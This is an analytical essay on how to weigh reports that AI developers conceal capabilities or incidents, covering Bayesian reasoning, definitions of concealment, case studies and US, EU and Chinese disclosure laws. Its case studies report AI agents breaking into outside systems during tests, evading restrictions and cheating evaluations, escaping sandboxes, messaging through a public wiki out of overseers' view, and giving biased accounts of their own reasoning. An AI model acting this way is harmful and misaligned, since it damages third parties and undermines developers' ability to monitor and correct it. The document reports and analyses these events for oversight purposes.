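# How likely is it that AI developers are hiding capabilities or incidents? Weighing reports of concealment

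## The question and the arithmetic it needs

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and they are regularly accused of withholding some of that knowledge. The accusation may come from a newspaper, an employee, a rival or a government, and it may concern a system's capabilities, an accident, or a system still in training. Concealment means knowingly keeping a fact from someone who has a right to it, or whom the company has led to believe otherwise. Accusations usually become public well before anyone can settle them, so readers have to decide in the meantime how much to believe.

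On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state also alleged that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had published and more than outside researchers had found on their own. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office puts the figure at "at least 80" and complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about those events, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

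Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, and a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said then that the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By November the state described what it had received as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and some redacted correspondence. Pusateri responded that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, had published technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the statements that NPR and the Associated Press carried, he did not dispute the number.

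Readers can't tell whether OpenAI hid dozens of incidents, because they can't see the company's logs or its answers to the subpoena. Perhaps its managers knew of eighty serious failures and decided to keep quiet. Perhaps the eighty include many trivial test results that no company would publish, or staff were still working through the records. OpenAI may also have been unaware of some incidents for a while. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and shut down the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. No court has tested the state's account, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges its facts "based on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a party believes but does not know first-hand.

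### Who is in a position to know

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most direct access to the facts. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. A developer knows what its own monitoring detects, which may not be everything that happened.

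Regulators can demand documents but may wait a long time for them. They include state attorneys general and the US Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue a company for misrepresenting how safe its systems are. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US duty to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models but depend on developers for access to unreleased ones. Private outside evaluators do similar work, often at the developer's invitation. OpenAI commissioned an independent report on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has hired a safety organisation to examine how its models behave.

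Staff see parts of the truth early and take a risk by talking about them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny giving confidential information to an outsider. Twenty House Democrats have called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI exactly what the researchers shared and with whom.

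The press mostly depends on such people. For The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reporters viewed messages in which two employees told executives, months before the July attack, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could ship on time. Unnamed workers supplied the rest, including the claim that no new security measures followed. The part backed by messages deserves somewhat more trust than the part that rests on memory, although in both cases somebody chose what to share with the reporters.

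### Capabilities, incidents and training

"They're hiding something" can refer to three quite different things.

One thing a developer could hide is a model's capabilities. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network. A developer can know the results long before it releases the model. It may also never release the model and instead keep it for internal deployment, which means using it in the developer's own work. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people inside are arguing about whether to keep future models for internal deployment only. Part of this is already public. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician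 has used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Outsiders can therefore know that a gap exists, but it is much harder for them to see how wide it is and in which fields.

The California suit is about incidents, and published counts of them vary widely. OpenAI had disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by 16 September 2026, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026). The New York Times counted about a dozen, and California's figure is eighty. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not public.

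The gap between six and tens of thousands is not evidence of a cover-up, because the large figure covers two companies, includes failed attempts, and counts tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces many episodes. Anthropic reported that one model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts, though ordinary testing should produce a lower rate. Whether a developer has hidden "incidents" therefore depends heavily on what the accuser counts as an incident.

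Training activity is the least visible of the three. In a training run, a developer uses computation, often a very large amount, to adjust a model's internal values until it performs well. OpenAI announced in September that it had paused training of its most capable models, and the House Democrats want the pause to last until independent oversight is in place. Without that oversight, the public has little besides OpenAI's word that the pause is real. But few people think the public should see everything about a training run. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) called for developers to report much more than they did at the time, but proposed that details of current and upcoming runs go only to governments. Evidence of dangerous capabilities and records of safety incidents, including near misses, would go to other developers and independent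 experts as well as governments.

### From a report to a probability

A reader who cannot check an accusation can still reason about it systematically using Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory. The simplest version of the rule uses odds.

Three quantities matter. The prior is the probability a reader gives the claim before taking the report into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the claim once the report has been taken into account. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

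posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With C for the claim and R for the report, the same thing in symbols is

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain company hid a certain incident, which is odds of 1:19. A newspaper then reports that the company did hide it, and the reader judges such a report six times as likely if the company hid the incident as if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6:19, which is a probability of 6/(6 + 19), or 24%.

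Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 companies in the same position, of which 50 hid the incident and 950 did not. If the newspaper runs its story about 60% of the companies that hid it and 10% of those that did not, it accuses 30 guilty companies and 95 innocent ones. Of the 125 companies accused, 30 are guilty, or 24%.

Starting from 5%, a report that is six times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false still leaves the accusation more likely false than true. Many people find that result too low because such a report sounds close to proof. It would raise the probability to 86% for someone who started at even odds. Even from 5%, the report makes the accusation almost five times as probable, which is plenty to justify an investigation.

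Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the likelihood ratio, especially its denominator, which is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were false. Pusateri's statement that OpenAI takes these problems seriously has a ratio of about 1, so it tells us almost nothing, since a spokesperson would say it whether or not the company was hiding anything. California's charge that OpenAI misled the public probably deserves a ratio above 1, but not a large one. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state is suing under a law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and lawyers using such a law have reason to allege deception even when their case is middling. The figure of eighty is better evidence that OpenAI had more incidents than it had published, because the state attributes the figure to OpenAI itself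 and would soon be caught if it had invented the admission.

The 5% prior and the likelihood ratio of six are both judgements, so using a single value for each makes the result look more precise than it is. It's better to use ranges. If the prior could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and the likelihood ratio anywhere from 3 to 10, then the posterior runs from about 6% (odds of 3 to 49) to about 53% (odds of 10 to 9). Although that range is wide, it doesn't justify either calling the company guilty or dismissing the story.

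### Which claim is on trial

The prior depends on the exact claim, and people who argue about concealment switch between three versions without noticing. The weakest is that some AI developer is hiding something. A stronger version is that a named developer is hiding something, and the strongest is that the named developer hid one particular thing.

Each version needs everything the one before it needs, and then something more, so its probability can only stay level or drop. Invented numbers show how steep the drop can be. Say there are ten developers, and each has a 20% chance of hiding something serious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is doing so is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For any one named developer it is 20%. Now suppose that a developer with something to hide has a one in four chance of having hidden the particular incident in the accusation. That brings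 the prior down to 5%, the figure in the worked example. (Real developers face similar pressures and similar laws, so their behaviour isn't independent. This pulls the 89% down, though never below the 20% for a single company.)

Someone can therefore be nearly sure that the industry keeps secrets and still reasonably give a specific accusation a prior of one in twenty. It is a mistake to apply the 89% to the specific accusation, as in "of course they're hiding it, they all hide things". A company's defenders make the reverse mistake when it refutes one accusation and they conclude that it has nothing to hide.

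A report can also strongly support one version of the claim and barely support another. Mills's sources in September were talking about OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they were right, there were unpublished incidents, but readers learned very little about any single one, or about whether anybody had a right to hear of it. The eighty incidents in the California suit all concern OpenAI. But, as Bonta complained, the company has not supplied the details of dozens of them, so nobody outside it can say which of those, if any, it should have disclosed.

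The House Democrats' letter makes a much more specific claim, that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter did not mention the two employees' warnings about monitoring. This identifies the company, the missing fact, the people who did not receive it and the date. A claim this specific has a lower prior than a general suspicion, but it is far easier to check, since anyone with a copy of the reply can see whether it mentions the warnings.

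## What counts as concealment

OpenAI's reply to the House Democrats could have left out the two employees' warnings without anyone trying to hide them. Whoever drafted the letter may not have known about the warnings, or may have read the question more narrowly than the Democrats meant it. Calling the omission concealment is a claim about what people at the company knew and intended, which the letter alone can't establish.

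An accusation of concealment is correct when all of these are true:

1. There is a fact, such as a test result or a break-in.
2. The developer knows it.
3. Somebody else doesn't.
4. That person has a right to the fact, or the developer is misleading them about it.
5. The developer means to keep it from them.

If there was no such capability or incident, the accusation is wrong, though the accuser may be honest. For example, an employee might see the log of a simulated attack and think the attack was real. If one of the other conditions isn't met, the case can still look just like concealment to an outsider.

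### Ignorance, delay and other near misses

A developer can't conceal a fact it doesn't know. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this point in Infosecurity Magazine, saying, "You can't disclose what you can't see." In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a small German wiki as a message board. About 18,000 messages had piled up there in public before outside researchers worked out what they were.

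It is also hard to say what a company "knows". An engineer may know about a failure that the chief executive has never heard of, so a spokesperson can deny it in good faith. The denial is still false, and if a manager kept the news from senior staff, that manager concealed the failure even though the spokesperson did not.

A developer might deliberately stay ignorant, for example by cancelling a test because it fears the result, or by telling staff not to put their worries in writing. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. It can do as much damage as concealment, but it doesn't quite meet the five conditions because the developer has no result to hide. The New York Times' story about the monitoring warnings may describe both wilful blindness and concealment. If the story is accurate, OpenAI's executives knew that nobody was properly monitoring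 the models, and they could conceal that fact even though they didn't know what the models were doing unmonitored.

A developer that delays disclosure intends to tell people eventually. It may need time to check what happened, warn a victim, or fix a security hole before attackers read about it. Delay becomes concealment when the developer waits to keep people ignorant, for instance until a customer has signed a contract. Outsiders can rarely see the motive, so they must judge by how long the developer waited and what it did in the meantime.

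Developers can often lawfully withhold a fact because nobody outside the company has a right to it. Such a right may come from a statute or from the developer's own promise, and promises vary in strength. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes two of them. In a policy it has since rewritten, Anthropic said "we will notify" a US government body if a model needed protections above a certain level on the company's own safety scale. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that nobody had dealt with. If both companies' models had met these conditions and neither company had told the government, Anthropic would have broken its promise, while DeepMind could have replied that it had only stated an aim.

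Many events may fall under neither a clear law nor a promise. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that it and other AI companies "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. OpenAI benefits from saying so, since it is hard to breach an undefined duty. But researchers with no such interest have found a similar gap in the guidance on models that developers use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law and the European Union's code of practice both require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies which information developers should disclose.

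Selective disclosure means telling only some people, or telling only some of the facts. Telling only some people can be entirely proper. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give the public high-level summaries and give regulators or trusted outsiders the sensitive details, because full publication could help competitors, or help people and misaligned models evade safeguards. Giving everyone only some of the facts is more suspect, since a true statement can mislead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it became known only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the supposedly independent benchmark. People who read about the score lacked a fact they needed to judge it. That was concealment if OpenAI meant them to think the benchmark was independent, which the order of events alone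 doesn't prove.

### Ezell and Bucknall's four types

Companies can also keep people from understanding a risk without hiding any particular fact. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) examines how tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies handled evidence about their products, and sorts the practices that AI developers might copy into four types.

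*Information generation* is influence over what research people do and how they do it. This includes refusing to run a test, which lets a developer truthfully say it knows of no problem. A developer can also run only the tests it expects a model to pass and publish all the results, which would be selective disclosure at an earlier stage, when it chooses the tests.

*Information visibility* is control over what the developer shares inside and outside the company. Of the four, it is the closest to concealment in the ordinary sense. But a developer also controls visibility when it keeps a trade secret, so this control doesn't prove concealment unless someone shows that people had a right to the information or were given a false impression. Control over internal sharing matters because it affects who at the company knows enough to tell the truth.

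*Perceived information credibility* concerns how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it. A company can influence both even when the evidence is already public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws the same lesson from the tobacco industry, that companies can distort public understanding "despite available evidence". Strictly, a company that attacks sound published research is hiding something only if its own staff privately accept the research, in which case it is hiding what they believe.

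*Information acknowledgment* covers ways of avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. A developer may know every detail of an event and still decline to classify it as an incident. This could explain much of the gap between the various counts of OpenAI's incidents. A low count is misleading if the developer lets readers assume that the list is complete, but not if the developer explains what it counts.

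Ezell and Bucknall's typology is therefore broader than concealment. It covers anything that gets in the way of managing risks, including some practices that involve no secret. Of the seven groups of remedies they present, mandatory experiments would do the most to counter a refusal to look for risks, and protection for people who report risks would do the most to counter secrecy. They also list expanding legal privileges. If that let companies study their own risks without creating evidence for future lawsuits, it could encourage them to look harder, but it could also give them a lawful way to keep the findings private.

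### Anthropic's fourth break-in

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test and read personal information about someone connected with the organisation. Anthropic told the public on 9 September, about eight months later, but says it was unaware of the break-in for at least six of those months.

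Anthropic had disclosed three similar cases on 30 July. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test, from tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic says this search missed a set of transcripts, including those of the January break-in. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

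On this account, Anthropic didn't know about the January break-in until August. It was then slow to disclose it, taking between nine and thirty-nine days, depending on when in August it found out. The organisation that Claude broke into presumably had the strongest claim to be told, but Anthropic couldn't have told it before August. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. It reports finding nothing else as serious. A company that wanted to hide the January case would have had little reason to look for more.

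Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic. METR can check it better than other outsiders can, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks. The verdict could change if METR learned, for example, that an engineer had noticed the open internet connection in the spring and a manager had told them to leave it alone. That would be a refusal to look, or outright concealment if the engineer had also seen the break-in. It is also uncomfortable that Anthropic might not have found the missing transcripts if it hadn't been preparing for an outside investigation.

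In September, Anthropic also corrected its July explanation that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation. The company now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. The public had the wrong explanation for almost six weeks, but unless Anthropic knew better in July, that was an error and not a deception. The company blames its wish to disclose quickly for both the limited search and the premature explanation. The excuse is convenient, but it describes a real trade-off, because developers will publish sooner and get more wrong if the public treats every delay as a cover-up.

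### The model that Britain did not test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026. A week later the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give the model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The institute had never missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

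Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times article. Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

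Anthropic withheld the model, but the institute knew that the model existed and that it didn't have access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, so Parliament knew too. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, so Anthropic had no general obligation to provide it. None of the reports claims that Anthropic lied to the institute. The people with an interest knew the central fact and had no evident right to the model, so the case fails two of the five conditions for concealment.

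Anthropic did not disclose why it hadn't shared Mythos 5.1 with the British institute. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it not to. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them, and a British official confirmed this, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A government request is therefore the most likely explanation for Mythos 5.1 as well, but this isn't certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the story came out just after the companies had launched newer models. A US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps US officials had already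 finished testing Astra, or perhaps the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

The case would not fit the five conditions even if Anthropic's motive was to avoid another report like the institute's recent one on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an earlier model, Mythos 5, as a more suspicious reader might suggest. A developer that keeps a tester away prevents a finding from being made, which belongs under Ezell and Bucknall's information generation. It would be concealment if Anthropic's own tests had revealed a danger and the company had told British officials there was none. That accusation is far more serious than the one in the Financial Times and would need its own evidence.

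### A model that OpenAI announced and kept

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. The model took 88 hours and used up to 10,000 agents, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. OpenAI said the model was more powerful than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages.

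OpenAI therefore had a better model than the one it sold, and said so within two weeks of the date it gave for the start of training. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from its internal model, with estimates of the computing power used and figures for how many problems the model had attempted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Without the number of attempts, a list of successes could make a model look much more reliable than it is.

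The announcement also left open whether OpenAI had used other researchers' data. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the same problem with a colleague at Anthropic and had used OpenAI's tools, said he did not know whether the company had used their data, but that he was accusing nobody. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Outsiders can't verify the first claim. The second is somewhat more believable because OpenAI admitted uncertainty where a flat denial would have suited it better.

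Mathematical results also reveal little about whether a model would be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, among other things, how their internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking, how long the models work without human direction, and how the developer has tested its safeguards. Proofs contain none of this information. OpenAI set up a group of mathematicians to advise on reviewing and publishing results, but told them they would have no say over the pace of internal progress. OpenAI may be acting lawfully if it has told the public nothing about the model's hacking ability, but it has concealed a fact if it has told a regulator that the ability is modest while its own tests show otherwise.

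### A better model and a misled regulator

The claim that a company has a better model than it sells should get a high prior for almost any frontier developer at almost any time. Developers start on the next model while they are still selling the last, and they often announce the better model before releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI publicised a model that had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that the company said it had no plans to release anything similar for months. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its first Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

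"The company misled a regulator about that model" requires much more to be true than the claim that the model exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that a developer has a better model than it sells. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a regulator has asked about the model or has a right to information about it. If so, there is a 20% chance that the regulator got a false or incomplete answer, and if that happened, a 40% chance that the developer did it deliberately. Multiplying the four gives a 3.8% chance that the developer misled a regulator.

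Suppose a newspaper proves that the better model exists. The 95% becomes 100%, and the probability that the developer misled a regulator rises from 3.8% to 4%. The story may be accurate, and people may have good reasons to be alarmed by it, but it is almost no evidence of deception. To change the 4% much, a reporter would have to find out what officials asked about the model and what the people who answered them knew at the time.

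## What developers and governments are obliged to disclose

What a developer must tell officials, and whether it must tell them before they ask, depends on where it operates and what has happened. A company can legally withhold a frightening test result for a year, but it might have only hours to report a more routine failure of its computer network.

Disclosure laws differ in who must report, what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due, what happens to a company that fails to report, and whether they cover models the public can't use. The trigger matters most to someone judging an accusation, because the law doesn't require a company to report events that fall outside it, however short the deadline or large the fine.

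In the United States the most specific duties are in state law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York copied most of its wording into the RAISE Act, whose final text came from the New York State Senate (2026). Illinois's SB 315 defines such incidents identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, who don't give its deadline or penalty. The definition covers four kinds of event:

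- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

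A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

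| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline | Penalty | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | Incidents count. Large developers also send summaries of risk assessments on internal use |
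| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same as California | A state agency | — | — | The state collects assessments of internal use |
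| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly. Notice of a large model can fall due before release, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market |
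| US securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | Only if the incident meets the same test |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures and 2025 incident-reporting measures | Providers of public AI services; network operators | Launch of a service that could sway public opinion; serious network incidents | Cyberspace authorities | Four hours for most operators in serious cases; one hour for critical infrastructure | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws | The 2023 measures exempt systems not offered to the public; network incidents still count |

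Britain has no statute that makes AI developers report incidents or dangerous capabilities. Like any company, they must tell the data-protection regulator about most breaches of personal data, but otherwise the government depends on what developers agree to share.

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company whose lawyers spend a month deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. That argument is much harder to make in New York, where the 72-hour period also begins once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Neither period begins while the developer is unaware of the event. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected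 for 72 days. Even if the tip had been reportable, neither period would have begun until late September.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's 3% penalty would be $300 million. New York's higher figure for repeat violations comes from BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. Only the state attorney general can enforce the New York law, because private citizens have no right to sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

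The public may never learn that a developer filed an incident report, so an incident that a newspaper uncovers may already have been reported to the state. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York also exempts them, but from 2028 its new office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, combined information.

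Both states also forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This matters for concealment because the ban applies even when nothing has happened that the developer must report. A company that is free to stay silent about an unreleased model still may not tell the public that the model is safe when its own tests indicate a catastrophic risk.

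The securities rule was written to address ordinary hacking. It covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them, so when an agent breaks into somebody else's network, the victim is the more obvious company to report. Merken and Scarcella also point to laws in all 50 states that require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These laws can bring an AI incident to light, but they could miss a far more alarming one in which the agent never reached such data.

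China mainly requires AI developers to report to the state, not to the public. A Chinese developer that has said nothing in public may have reported an incident to the cyberspace authorities within hours, or it may have had a dangerous test result that no rule required it to report. Foreign readers usually can't tell which. If a Chinese and an American company have published different numbers of incidents, readers also can't infer that the one with fewer is hiding more.

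### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Writing for Lawfare in July 2026, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws "arguably" did not oblige OpenAI to report that month's attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal test of its agents' hacking ability.

Three of the four triggers need actual harm, and nothing then known about the breach came close. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was limited. (The same requirement means that thieves could copy the weights of a frontier model and its developer would owe no report under that trigger unless somebody got hurt.)

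That leaves the trigger for deception, which has several elements that must all be present.

Under SB 53, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got round restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the people who set it. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. It wasn't clear from the public accounts in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The law doesn't define deception, and an agent can get past a control by finding a gap in it, without deceiving anyone.

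The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it probably did. OpenAI was running an evaluation, with the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests turned off, but it wanted to measure hacking inside a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company or to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI.

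Finally, the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and the breach fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. There is still a decent argument that the episode qualifies, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents had just done both. The law doesn't specify the baseline for the increase, so a court could rule either way.

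Invented numbers show how much the combination matters. Suppose a lawyer gives the deception element a 60% chance of being met, the element about the test 85%, and the increased-risk element 35%, and treats them as independent. The chance that all of them are met is about 18%. If the argument from the definition persuades the lawyer to double the 35% to 70%, the result is still only about 36%. So a reader can find the breach appalling and still think it more likely than not that the law required no report. (New York's law could not have applied in any case, since it wasn't yet in force.)

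A mandatory report wouldn't have contained much either. On California's form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI's voluntary account covered much of that. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to notice the attack, and whether it should have anticipated the attack from similar incidents. The form has no specific questions about any of these.

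They also object that the law requires a report only after somebody has established that a model was deceptive or showed a new level of danger, when officials need the report to find that out. They would require short reports of anything unexpected, of advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and of serious security failures. This would bring in more minor events, but they answer that a brief report takes little effort, so the narrow definition can be kept for more demanding disclosures.

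Europe's code would have fit the event better. Companies that follow it should report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even without proof of deception. But one of the models was unreleased, and the EU Act's exemption for testing might have covered it. The European Commission also gained the power to fine such developers only in August, after the breach.

### Training runs and internal use

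California and New York require a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, so thousands of the developer's own employees could use a model every day without triggering the report. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a sufficiently large model, but neither law requires it to announce the training run.

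The California and New York laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer can set that other schedule itself in California but needs the state's agreement in New York. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required public disclosure of the assessments, but the legislature made the summaries confidential.

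The word "any" leaves a gap. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. The two states limit this incentive somewhat by requiring a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages the risks of internal use. Skipping an assessment promised in the framework could break the law. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague promise about testing is easier to keep than a detailed one and gives the state less to enforce.

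The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. Notification can be due before release, though the exemption for research and testing makes the duty less certain for a model that a company never intends to sell.

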